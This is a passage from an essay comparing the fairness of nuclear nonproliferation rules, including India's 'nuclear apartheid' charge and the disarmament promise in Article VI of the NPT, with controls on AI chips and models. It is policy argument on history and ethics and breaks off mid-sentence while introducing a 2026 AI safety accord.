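A charge of hypocrisy is about the critic. Bass quotes the Iranian government's 2005 complaint that the United States, the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war, had made itself "the prime preacher in the nuclear field". Philosophers treat such charges as a question of standing, the right to blame someone. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, discusses the example of Owen, who blames Olivia for littering despite his own record. Olivia did do something wrong, but many people feel that Owen is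 in no position to reproach her.

One way to tell hypocrisy from a double standard is to imagine a different critic. If New Zealand, which has no nuclear weapons, made the same demand of Iran, the charge of hypocrisy would disappear, but the objection that the NPT lets five states keep weapons it denies to Iran would remain. A critic's hypocrisy also does not make the criticised act right; as Bass puts it, one man's repeated lies do not entitle everyone else to lie.

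Charges of hypocrisy and of double standards overlap. Bloomfield, in *The Character of the Hypocrite*, defines acting hypocritically as using a double standard to gain a wrongful advantage. On that definition, every hypocritical act involves a double standard, but an official who applies a rule inconsistently out of carelessness, with nothing to gain, is not acting hypocritically.

Governments also make both charges to change the subject. Afronomicslaw's *International Law and Double Standards* (2025) observes that an accusation of double standards can be used to call for more consistent rules or to deflect criticism. Eisentraut, in *Standard Deviation*, adds that some accusers want to discredit the idea of universal rules. O'Brien and Whelan, in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, argue that calling out political hypocrisy is worse than the hypocrisy itself. But an accuser with bad motives may still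 be right about the rule, and Lewis warns against assuming that all such allegations are made in bad faith.

The motives behind a rule are a separate matter too. A government that disliked one AI company could ban all models above a certain size, hoping to hurt that company most. The motive would be bad, but the ban would apply to every developer. Bass imagines the opposite case, a rule that is both unequal and racist. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union had denied your country nuclear weapons for openly racist reasons, and had then destroyed each other in the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks your relief at escaping their fate would outweigh your anger at their bigotry. A country may thus be better off without a weapon even if others withheld it for a disgraceful reason, though that does not make their treatment of the country fair.

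Motive still matters as evidence. If officials say a control is about security but keep making exceptions that security cannot explain, there is reason to doubt that security is the real basis for the distinction.

### Two ways to restore equality

Proving a double standard does not establish what should replace it. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984). Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, was entitled to a social security benefit as a husband, but his government pension cancelled it out. A woman in the same position would have kept her benefit under a temporary exception. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the exception, everyone would lose it, so Mathews could win his case without gaining any money.

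The Court let Mathews sue anyway. It held that a government can satisfy a right to equal treatment either by extending a benefit to the people excluded or by withdrawing it from the people favoured, and that the right does not guarantee any particular sum. Mathews then lost, because the justices accepted that the exception, which lasted five years, protected people who had planned their retirement around the old rules. The NPT also made an exception for states that had built their defences around nuclear weapons before the treaty existed, but it set no time limit.

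For nuclear weapons, the two remedies of letting every state have them and banning them for all would have very different results. In 1965, soon after its own first test, China proposed to help Indonesia acquire the bomb, and Indonesia's foreign minister hoped that more African and Asian countries would do the same. In 2017, 122 states without nuclear weapons endorsed a treaty to ban them for everyone. Both policies would end the privilege of the five. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Ford (2011) rejects fairness as the standard for judging nuclear policy and notes that critics of the NPT's inequality have used it to argue for both remedies.

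Whether to extend something to everyone or withdraw it from everyone depends on whether it is good to have. Most people would extend a pension and withdraw a bomb. Most uses of AI chips are closer to the pension, so selling chips more widely is a more natural remedy than banning them for everyone. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is harder to classify, because wider access would help both the people who repair software and those who attack it. If such a model is too dangerous for anyone to have, equality would require the state imposing the controls to limit its own companies as well.

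### Questions to ask of a restriction

When a rule allows something to some and denies it to others, the difference between them should bear on the danger the rule is supposed to reduce. A doctor's training meets this test because it makes misuse of morphine less likely. Nationality, the criterion in the June order, was a poor guide to who would misuse a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers put the burden of proof on whoever favours unequal shares. That principle concerns members of a single political community, but Tannenwald reaches a similar position for states because they claim equal sovereignty.

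A government that writes a rule for others and exempts itself has an interest in which differences count as grounds for exemption. The distinction it chooses may still be sound, but outsiders have more reason to check it. They have the same reason to check later decisions about exemptions. Müller treats the exclusion of developing countries from "exporter clubs" as a procedural injustice, separate from the dispute over how much technology they receive.

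One test of whether unequal rules amount to a double standard is whether a state's status can change. In medicine, a student can qualify as a doctor, and a doctor can lose a licence for misconduct. The NPT's cut-off date prevents states from gaining or losing recognised nuclear-weapon status, while the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country improve its terms by agreement with Washington.

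Whether unequal rules are fair depends partly on what the excluded get in return. Rules that limit who may handle morphine, for example, still let patients receive it. The NPT promised non-nuclear states more than CoCom offered its targets, but it also matters whether the nuclear states keep their promises. Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador, said that his region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

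## India's charge of nuclear apartheid

Badr spoke for states that had joined the nuclear treaty and felt cheated by it. India never joined. Its officials and strategists objected to the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which they called "nuclear apartheid" after South Africa's system of racial separation. This is India's best-known objection, and it does not depend on a broken promise. The phrase is older than the treaty, and the Indian diplomat credited with it was more concerned about civil technology than about bombs.

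### Where the phrase came from

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC), which met in Geneva from 1962, worked out much of the treaty's detail. India was a member as a non-aligned state. In March 1967 India's foreign minister, M.C. Chagla, told the Parliament of India (1967) that the treaty should not be discriminatory or unequal, or hold back peaceful nuclear science in developing countries.

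Two months later V.C. Trivedi, India's delegate in Geneva, said that countries with civil nuclear programmes could "tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" that held back their development. Hamidi (2019), in *Law as discursive resource*, quotes this remark and credits India with coining the term in these talks. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC)'s *Final verbatim record of the 298th meeting* (1967) dates the session to 23 May. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study from an Indian defence institute, attributes the remark to another Indian delegate, M.A. Husain. But the ENDC record shows Trivedi still speaking for India ten meetings later, so Hamidi is probably right.

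Trivedi meant almost the opposite of what the phrase later came to mean. India could tolerate a few states having the bomb, but it would not accept limits on civil technology. The dispute was over peaceful nuclear explosions, which the United States and the Soviet Union were then exploring for construction work. The United States wanted to keep the explosives to itself and sell the service to other countries. Indian delegates rejected this as "atomic apartheid" and a commercial monopoly.

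The weakness in India's position was that a nuclear explosive for digging a canal can also destroy a city. Ethiopia's delegate admitted this in the same talks, while still objecting that a ban would deprive poor countries of a tool of development. Husain also admitted it in a confidential note of April 1968, where he called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable".

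India also wanted protection from China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. In April 1967 a senior Indian official told the news agency AFP that India would renounce the bomb if the major nuclear powers guaranteed it effective protection against China, according to Dawn. An Indian envoy visited the major capitals that month to ask for this guarantee. The powers preferred to offer assurances through the UN Security Council, and only to states that signed the treaty.

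India's principled objections were useful to its government, which had other reasons to stay out of the treaty. IDSA reconstructs the decision from official papers of April 1968, including Husain's note. Husain doubted India's complaint that the treaty did nothing about the growth of existing arsenals, because most delegations saw the treaty as a way to stop the bomb spreading to more states. He recommended repeating the complaint anyway, to justify the decision not to sign. He also advised against dwelling on China, partly because the nuclear powers might respond by offering more guarantees. A committee of senior officials then agreed that India should vote for any stronger disarmament clause and say that the clause did not go far enough. In June the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India abstained.

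These papers damage India's reputation for disinterested principle, but they do not show that the treaty was equal. Sweden, which had no bomb and firmly supported the treaty, also saw it as unequal. Its delegate told the CCD, the Geneva committee's successor, that the treaty was "discriminatory by nature" but that every state should still support it.

By the 1990s the phrase "nuclear apartheid" referred mainly to weapons. K. Subrahmanyam, India's leading strategic thinker, wrote that the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 had produced "a perpetual nuclear apartheid treaty". He made the racial meaning explicit by describing an apartheid regime for the world's "nonwhite nations". India carried out five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended India's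 tests that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*.

### Singh's argument

Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, moves between principle, history and complaints about China. The central argument has four steps:

1. All states' security interests are equal and legitimate.
2. The five nuclear powers believe that nuclear weapons make them more secure, since they insist on keeping them.
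3. If deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate) works for them, there is no reason why it should not work for India.
4. So either every state gives up nuclear weapons, or India may have them too.

To get from the fourth step to the tests, Singh has to show that general disarmament was not on offer. He lists India's own proposals, from a halt to testing in 1954 to a phased elimination of all nuclear weapons in 1988, and says the nuclear powers rejected most of them. He then argues that the 1995 extension permanently legitimized the five powers' arsenals. Until then, in his account, India could have kept the ability to build a bomb without openly building one.

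Singh uses the word "apartheid" for the division between states protected by nuclear weapons and states that are not. This differs from the treaty's two classes because many states without nuclear weapons rely on an ally that has them. He describes a zone of nuclear protection "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", adds the rest of the Americas, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and notes that China has its own arsenal. In his account, only Africa and southern Asia are left outside. Trivedi had already objected in Geneva to dividing the world into nuclear states, their allies, and non-aligned states with neither weapons nor protectors.

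Singh adds that the tests broke no treaty obligation. India had never signed the NPT, so this is a strong answer to anyone who accused it of cheating on the treaty, but it does not settle whether testing was wise or right.

### Equal security and equal weapons

Few people would deny that India's security matters as much as France's. But Pakistan's matters just as much, and on Singh's premises Pakistan was equally entitled to test. Bass describes the result, which political scientists call the security dilemma. A state arms to make itself safer, its rival does the same, and both end up less safe. He also counts the fear of extermination as a harm to people in neighbouring countries, even if nobody ever uses the weapons.

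An equal claim to security therefore does not by itself amount to a claim to a particular weapon. A reliable guarantee against China might have met India's claim without a bomb. Singh says India looked for guarantees and found none. That is broadly true, but Husain's note suggests that by 1968 some officials preferred not to be offered a guarantee, because it would have weakened the case for staying out of the treaty.

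Singh's point about allies makes the inequality look worse than the treaty's text does. Japan could build nuclear weapons but has chosen to depend on American ones, so its non-nuclear status is a poor measure of how much it relies on them. India could have looked for a nuclear ally too, but it would have had to give up non-alignment, and it is fair to ask why a state should have to join a bloc to be safe.

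However, Singh overstates how well protected the states between Vancouver and Vladivostok were. Ukraine, which lies in that zone, gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for a Russian assurance in 1994, and Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. Bass calls this a disastrous counterexample to the idea that states can safely disarm in return for promises. It supports Singh's distrust of guarantees but undermines his view that nearly every other country had a dependable one. Not all the states outside his zone concluded that they needed a bomb, either. Much of Africa joined a treaty making the region nuclear-free.

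### Whether the bomb makes a state safer

The second step of the argument rests on what the nuclear powers believe, and they may be wrong. Bass cites five cases in which states without nuclear weapons attacked states that had them, including Argentina's invasion of the British-held Falklands in 1982 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. Fear of nuclear weapons may still have prevented other wars, which nobody can count, but these cases show that the weapons offer less protection than Singh's argument requires if India is to gain much from them.

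The argument is effective against the five recognized nuclear powers, though. A government that calls nuclear weapons essential to its own safety cannot easily tell India that they would be useless there. A later version of the argument in South Asian Voices quotes Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. By that rule, the five should not follow a principle that they will not let everyone follow.

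Bass replies that Kant's rule counts against India's tests, because its purpose is to avoid a world in which everyone does wrong. But this is compatible with India's use of Kant. If "keep nuclear weapons whenever you feel threatened" is a bad rule for everyone, it is bad for France as well as India. Kant's rule therefore gives India a good argument for French disarmament but a poor one for its own tests.

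### What could be different about South Asia

The best reply to Singh is to deny his third step. Deterrence may be more dangerous in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to the race or maturity of the people there, and Bass gives several. India and Pakistan share a border, so leaders would have very little time to decide how to respond to a missile. A small arsenal is easier to destroy in a first strike, which tempts an enemy to attack early and the owner to fire before losing it. New nuclear states may have weaker systems for controlling their weapons. A coup or an upheaval could also happen during a crisis.

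There is some evidence for this. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan and India fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Bass reports that the economist Amartya Sen and the political scientist Scott Sagan both think Pakistan's new weapons helped cause the war. If each side expects the other to do almost anything to avoid nuclear war, a smaller war can look less risky. Strobe Talbott, the American official who negotiated with Singh after the tests, recalls in Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004) that President Clinton helped defuse a conflict between the two countries that could have become nuclear.

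But the older nuclear powers do not have a clean record either. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at "between one out of three and even". Sagan found that established nuclear powers also had frightening accidents and errors. In his short essay *Proliferated Nuclear Ethics*, Bass (2020) quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who thought nobody "good enough, wise enough, steady enough" to control an arsenal as large as his own country's.

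South Asia differs from the Cold War powers in relevant ways, but the differences are of degree, and not all of them favour the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. They also do not match the NPT's division between those five and everyone else. The Soviet Union and China shared a long border and came close to war in 1969, yet the treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states. The regional argument is a good reason to worry about an Indian bomb, but it does not explain well why the treaty accepts a Chinese one.

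### The argument from consistency

Bass treats the charge of nuclear apartheid as an "argument from consistency" that if one country can have nuclear weapons, others can too. His main objection is that two wrongs do not cancel out. The force of this objection depends on what the speaker thinks of the weapons. George Fernandes, India's defence minister in 1998, conceded that the atom bomb was morally unacceptable and then asked why five nations with the bomb should tell India how to behave. Bass's objection defeats that position completely, because if the bomb is unacceptable, India should not build one, even though the five are in no position to lecture it.

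Singh calls India's bombs weapons of self-defence, so in his view the existing nuclear powers committed no wrong for India to copy. But this shifts the argument from equality to self-defence. If India needs a bomb because China has one and has attacked India before, it does not matter whether Britain has one too. Bass finds self-defence one of the more convincing arguments for proliferation, although he thinks few states can meet its conditions. Much of the essay's persuasiveness comes from the threat on India's border, and the complaint about equality adds less than the title suggests.

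Bass also points out that decent societies restrict dangerous things. If one neighbour buys a flamethrower, it isn't sensible to give one to everybody on the street. The comparison is a good argument against a general right to nuclear weapons, but it leaves out what annoys India most, which is that some nuclear-armed states helped write the rules and the rules let them keep their weapons.

Bass proposes a standard for judging any nuclear arsenal. The least bad case would be an accountable government facing an extreme threat that it could meet in no other way. It would use the weapons only for defence, help nobody else to get them, work for peace and disarm once the danger had passed. In his view, India is more accountable than Pakistan, but their quarrel is not such a threat, since India fared badly in the war of 1965 and still kept its freedoms and its democracy. Bass thinks the standard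 would probably disqualify every strategic arsenal in the world, including those of the five recognised nuclear powers.

Bass and Singh therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both reject a permanent privilege for five states. But if those states refuse to disarm, Singh concludes that India may arm, while Bass concludes that India is still bound by its duties to everyone else who would have to live with its weapons. Singh's conclusion follows only if an Indian bomb makes the world no more dangerous, or if India's gain in safety justifies the danger to others, and he shows neither.

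### Indian critics of the tests

Some of the harshest criticism of the argument came from India. In *India has shot itself in the head*, a column published in *The Times of India* six days after the first tests, the journalist Praful Bidwai (1998) called the principled case "contrived sophistry". He compared the government's public arguments with the letter Vajpayee sent to President Clinton on 11 May. By Bidwai's account, the letter cited the threat from China and Pakistan, did not mention the unequal nuclear order, and even offered to promote disarmament with the United States.

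He did not accept the security case either, arguing that threats to India had recently declined and that China had never tried nuclear blackmail against it. For half a century Indian governments had said that nuclear deterrence was immoral and did not work. A leader of the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation linked to Vajpayee's BJP, had also revealed that the party planned a test during its thirteen days in office in 1996, when it was about to lose a confidence vote. Himal's *Doomsday clock* likewise rejected the idea of an "anti-imperialist" bomb and pointed to India's improved relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka.

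Singh denied that domestic politics motivated the tests. He argued that a single simple device would have pleased voters, and that only a working deterrent required the range of designs India tested. This is a fair point about the number of tests, but it doesn't explain their timing, and a government can want both a deterrent and voters' approval.

The letter to Clinton is good evidence that regional threats mattered more to Vajpayee than equality did. It is weaker evidence that the appeal to equality was insincere, since Singh makes both arguments in his essay and a letter to an American president was an unlikely place to denounce American privilege. Even if the appeal was insincere, the complaint could still be valid. The critics' strongest objection is to the claim that the tests served disarmament, because India had spent decades asking the five recognized nuclear powers to give up their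 weapons and then became a nuclear power itself when they refused.

### What the word "apartheid" adds and hides

The comparison with South Africa was a clever choice because it moved far more people than a complaint about Article IX of the Nonproliferation Treaty would have. Hamidi traces its force to the 1955 conference of Asian and African states at Bandung, Indonesia, whose final communiqué called for both a ban on nuclear weapons and an end to racial discrimination. The phrase "nuclear apartheid" joined the two causes. It also drew attention to a real history of Western officials and writers treating non-Western peoples as unfit to have the bomb.

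But the racial reading of the treaty is inaccurate. China is one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, while Germany, Sweden and Canada are classed as non-nuclear-weapon states. South Africa's white government built nuclear weapons outside the treaty while it was enforcing apartheid.

The political scientist Shampa Biswas, who told Jadaliyya that she is a nuclear abolitionist, raises a deeper objection in an analysis that Hamidi quotes. She argues that people who use the phrase appeal to the "democratic entitlements" of sovereign states and overlook how undemocratic the weapons are. Apartheid denied people the vote, and the remedy was to give it to them. Calling the nuclear order apartheid treats the bomb like the vote, as something everyone should share in. But a bomb gives its owner power over people in other countries who have no say in its use. The owning state's citizens have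 little say either, since, as Bass notes, a nuclear crisis leaves no time to consult a legislature.

The phrase also hides inequality within states. Biswas observes that nuclear weapons have done little for the poor in India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. Apartheid wronged people, whereas governments complain of nuclear apartheid because of their own rank. Hamidi finds the same concern with rank in how governments use the phrase. Some governments seek a higher rank without rejecting the ranking itself. Pakistan cites nuclear apartheid as its reason for staying outside the treaty, yet wants recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. India sought similar recognition from Washington before its exemption from the suppliers' rules.

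Biswas is right that raising one more government's rank would leave most of the people affected no better off. But this criticism dismisses the grievance too quickly, because governments that care mainly about rank can still be correct that the ranking has no good basis.

### The charge and AI

Trivedi's complaint fits AI better than Singh's does. Most governments that cannot get enough chips, or access to the newest models, want them for banks, hospitals, factories and offices. They can explain what they are missing without proving that deterrence works. The loss is also wider, because a country without AI chips may fall behind in many industries at once, whereas a country can run its economy just as well without nuclear weapons.

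Several of Bass's replies are therefore less convincing when applied to AI. It is much harder to doubt that good medical software makes a country better off than to doubt that a bomb does. An American insurer also does nothing wrong by using a model to process claims, so an Indian insurer that wants to do the same is not asking to repeat a wrong. The comparison with licensing still holds, because a government may restrict a dangerous thing as long as the restriction matches the danger.

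The old dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions shows that the civil version of the charge is weak when civil and military uses can't be separated. India had a poor case for explosives of its own because nobody could separate the peaceful device from the weapon. An ordinary office assistant doesn't raise this problem, but a model that finds software flaws comes closer because attackers can use it too. India wanted Anthropic's Mythos model to repair flaws, as American banks did, and Singh's question is stronger in this case. If the model makes an American bank safer, why would it not do the same for an Indian one? The danger of misuse could justify treating them differently only if it is greater at the Indian bank.

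Restricted AI models even offer a weak counterpart to the nuclear umbrella. When Microsoft or Apple uses one to repair its own software, customers in India benefit. But nobody abroad will repair the software India wrote for its own use, and the Indian government has no say over which flaws the companies fix first.

The deterrence premise is relevant to some AI controls. American officials justified their chip controls on China partly by the use of computing in weapons design and military decisions. China could answer, as Singh did, that its security counts as much as America's. But this argument would not persuade American officials, because they are trying to stay ahead of a rival rather than apply a common standard to both countries.

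The image of a fixed caste does not carry over to AI. Singh wrote that nuclear-weapon status was an "objective reality" that others could not grant. He was wrong under the NPT, which recognizes only states that tested before 1967, so no later test could qualify India. His claim would hold for AI, because no treaty says who may count as a leading AI power, and a country whose developers build a frontier model has one whatever other governments call it. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders. The ranking can still be hard to change in practice, especially for a country that cannot make advanced chips and needs a rival's permission to buy them.

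If the concern is that countries will build more powerful AI systems that might endanger everyone, Bass's argument applies again, and one country's recklessness would not entitle another to be reckless. But his standard would also bind the countries already in the lead.

The closest AI parallel to apartheid is a rule that sorts individual people, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models did. Under the order, two engineers at neighbouring desks could have had different rights to the same software because one was a foreigner. Most people get their nationality, like their race, by birth, and the order took no account of what anyone had done. The similarity largely ends there. South Africa's government used race to decide where its own population could live, work and vote. The American order covered two products for 18 days and treated permanent residents like citizens. It never led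 to customers being treated differently, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The comparison would be much harder to dismiss if a permanent rule covered the models people need to do their jobs and companies could enforce it with passport checks.

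## The promise to disarm and its missing counterpart in AI

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so nobody had broken a treaty promise to it. The non-nuclear states that joined have a different complaint. They agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states undertook in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. Whether this breaches Article VI depends on exactly what the five undertook to do.

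### What Article VI requires

Christopher Ford, the George W. Bush administration's lead negotiator on the treaty, reads Article VI narrowly. In *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), he argued from the text and negotiating history that the article only requires states to pursue negotiations in good faith. On this view, a state that negotiates seriously and fails has complied, even if it keeps every warhead. Ford applied this test generously to Britain, writing in *Ford Responds to David Lowry* (2010) that it seemed to pass and citing a foreign secretary's 2007 call for new arms talks.

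Even on the narrow reading, a government that opens talks while intending to keep its weapons whatever happens is not negotiating in good faith. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely. If they are right, the five would have trouble passing even Ford's test.

The legal scholar Daniel Joyner defends a broader reading, in which the treaty is a contract with nonproliferation, peaceful use and disarmament as equal purposes. A review published by the Arms Control Association accuses him of selecting his facts but accepts that the nuclear powers' first drafts dealt only with nonproliferation, and that the articles on peaceful use and disarmament were added once non-nuclear states joined the talks. In *Misinterpreting the NPT* (2011), Ford called Joyner's argument the best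 legal case yet made for its side but thought it wrong on the main points. The drafting history shows that non-nuclear states wanted something in return, but they got little, since the final text has no timetable for disarmament.

The International Court of Justice (1996) came closer to the broad reading. The UN General Assembly had asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the main answer, and the president cast the deciding vote. But all fourteen, including the American, British, French, Russian and Chinese judges, agreed that there is a duty to pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The Court described Article VI as an obligation to achieve "a precise result", not only to behave in a certain way.

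The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind the five, and the General Assembly had not asked about disarmament. Ford calls the Court's comments legally ill founded and incoherent as a standard for judging compliance. The second criticism has some merit, because no state can conclude a negotiation alone. If Washington offered a serious deal and Moscow refused it, there would be no agreement, and the Court's formula would give no way to tell who was at fault. But the opinion does rule out treating talks as an end in themselves. If states must negotiate with the real aim of disarming, the two readings are similar, and the dispute is then about what the five have actually done.

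### The promises of 1995 and 2000

The non-nuclear states gave up their best means of enforcing the bargain when they agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, because they could no longer make a further extension depend on disarmament. The parties also adopted disarmament principles, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996.

Governments finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on time, but it has never entered into force because all 44 named states with nuclear reactors must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine states whose ratifications are still missing, including the United States, Russia and China.

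At the 2000 review conference, the five nuclear powers accepted a more detailed programme known as the "thirteen steps", which included an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Müller (2008), in *Zwischen Macht und Gerechtigkeit* ("Between Power and Justice"), describes how they abandoned it at the 2005 conference. The Americans said that a different government had made the commitment, and the French said that they should never have agreed to it. Britain did not object to the steps but sided with the United States. Russia and China excused their own departures by citing the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, and American plans for weapons in space. Müller writes that the non-nuclear states cared only that the five had walked away from an agreement that everyone else had thought secure.

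The thirteen steps were political commitments, and a new government can usually change its predecessor's policies. But a new Egyptian government could not justify building a bomb to Washington by saying that its predecessor had agreed to the 1995 extension. The extension was legally binding, while the disarmament programmes agreed with it and after it were not, so the non-nuclear states had accepted a permanent duty in exchange for promises that the nuclear states could withdraw.

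### Fewer warheads, but no more limits

The nuclear powers' best reply is that they have made large cuts. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states own nearly 11,700 of the remaining warheads. Most of the others belong to India, Pakistan and Israel.

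The timing of the cuts weakens this reply. Warhead numbers peaked sixteen years after the treaty took effect, although Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date". Most of the reductions came in the 1990s, and the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use, however, rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, to about 9,745, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

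China accounts for much of the recent growth. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Britain has raised its ceiling on warheads, and in March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal. The American and Russian stockpiles were roughly stable in 2025, but SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years.

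New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball notes that the two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972 and that no nuclear-armed state is negotiating any.

Müller also questions the cuts because the Bush administration made clear that they were meant to fit the arsenal to new circumstances, and it deliberately kept them reversible. A state can keep a promise for selfish reasons, so the reductions still count despite the motive. Reversibility is the bigger problem, because a government that stores warheads in case it wants them back has not gone very far towards giving them up.

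### The 2026 review conference

The parties met in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites was no longer in the text. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

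The two previous conferences had not broken down over disarmament either. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 because of a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 because of references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. So three failures in a row do not by themselves prove that the five broke Article VI. Disarmament had caused more trouble in earlier decades, and the Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* attributes failures at three of the first six review conferences to it.

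The drafts of the 2026 document are better evidence. The five disagreed about much else at the conference, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), they forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes that this is weaker than what Article VI already requires. The United Nations account lists other passages that were dropped, including criticism of arsenal expansion and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle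 the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

The draft still had some value. It referred to Article VI and would have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, including those that the United States and France had disowned. It would also have required the five to discuss their national reports with the other parties at the next conference. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the draft. When he proposed saving the section on the review process as a separate decision, Russia and China objected.

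### Waiting for safer conditions

The nuclear powers also argue that they can disarm only as fast as other states' conduct allows. This is reasonable up to a point. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties expected the five to make progress toward disarmament as international security permitted.

Each of the five can wait for another to disarm first. At the 2026 conference Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, criticised China's build-up and said that all five had responsibilities under Article VI, which was why Washington had proposed talks among them. Sun Xiaobo, China's head of disarmament policy, replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, though Russia's total arsenal is slightly larger than America's. Russia had offered to observe New START's limits for another year,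 and complained that the United States had not taken up the offer.

Each of these positions has some basis. American planners cannot ignore a rival that is adding warheads quickly, and China has little reason to accept a freeze when its arsenal is about a sixth the size of America's usable stockpile. These disagreements explain why the five have not signed a treaty, but not why they deleted a call to negotiate, since negotiation is how states would settle them.

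Britain and France have used an even looser version of the argument. Müller observed in 2008 that they could name no particular threat and cited an uncertain future, a reason that could equally entitle Tonga or Botswana to a bomb. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since given a more specific reason to worry to Britain and France, and also to Poland, which the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons.

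The complaint is weakest for the years after 1986, when Washington and Moscow negotiated and carried out deep cuts, and much stronger now. Even on Ford's reading, states must pursue negotiations, and in 2026 the five were not holding any and would not endorse a call for them. Kimball concludes that none of them can credibly claim to comply. The United States and Russia could each answer that the other ignored its offer, but that does not excuse their joint work on the draft.

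### Does one side's failure free the other?

Thomas Doyle, a political scientist who works on nuclear ethics, asks whether the non-nuclear states are still morally obliged to keep their part of the bargain if the five have not kept theirs.

If the treaty were a contract between two people, one side's failure to keep its promise might release the other, just as a builder who has not received the agreed payments may stop work. The broad reading suggests this comparison because it treats disarmament as what the nuclear powers owe in return for nonproliferation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, came close to this view after the 2026 conference, when she said the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations regardless. But she was warning about what might happen, and she also stressed that everyone's legal obligations remained.

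The contract comparison fails because the treaty has many parties. Brazil made its promise to Argentina as well as to the United States. Argentina has built no bomb, and it is safer because Brazil has none either. Nothing Washington has done releases Brazil from a promise that Argentina relies on. Bass's objection to India's tests applies here too, because people who would have to live near a new arsenal have an interest in preventing it, with or without a treaty.

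A non-nuclear state's response should also be proportionate to the failure. The five nuclear-weapon states have not fully disarmed and have lately stopped trying, but they did cut their arsenals by tens of thousands of warheads. Until they make progress, a non-nuclear state could fairly refuse new burdens, such as the Additional Protocol's more intrusive inspections, while still keeping its original promise not to arm. The five's failure is a much weaker reason to build a bomb, which would harm neighbours who had kept their word.

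### What governments have promised about their own AI

States can be accused of breaking a promise only if they made one, and they have made very few about AI. The states that restrict chips and models have not agreed to limit their own AI in return for others going without.

The US government has announced nearly the opposite. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and says the country must have the most powerful AI systems in the world. In his preface, quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

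The plan offers foreigners access to American AI by encouraging open-weight models and calling for exports to allies and partners. But it also aims to keep adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, and it doesn't promise even the closest allies that the United States will restrain itself.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, looks more like a counterpart to Article VI. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) President Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

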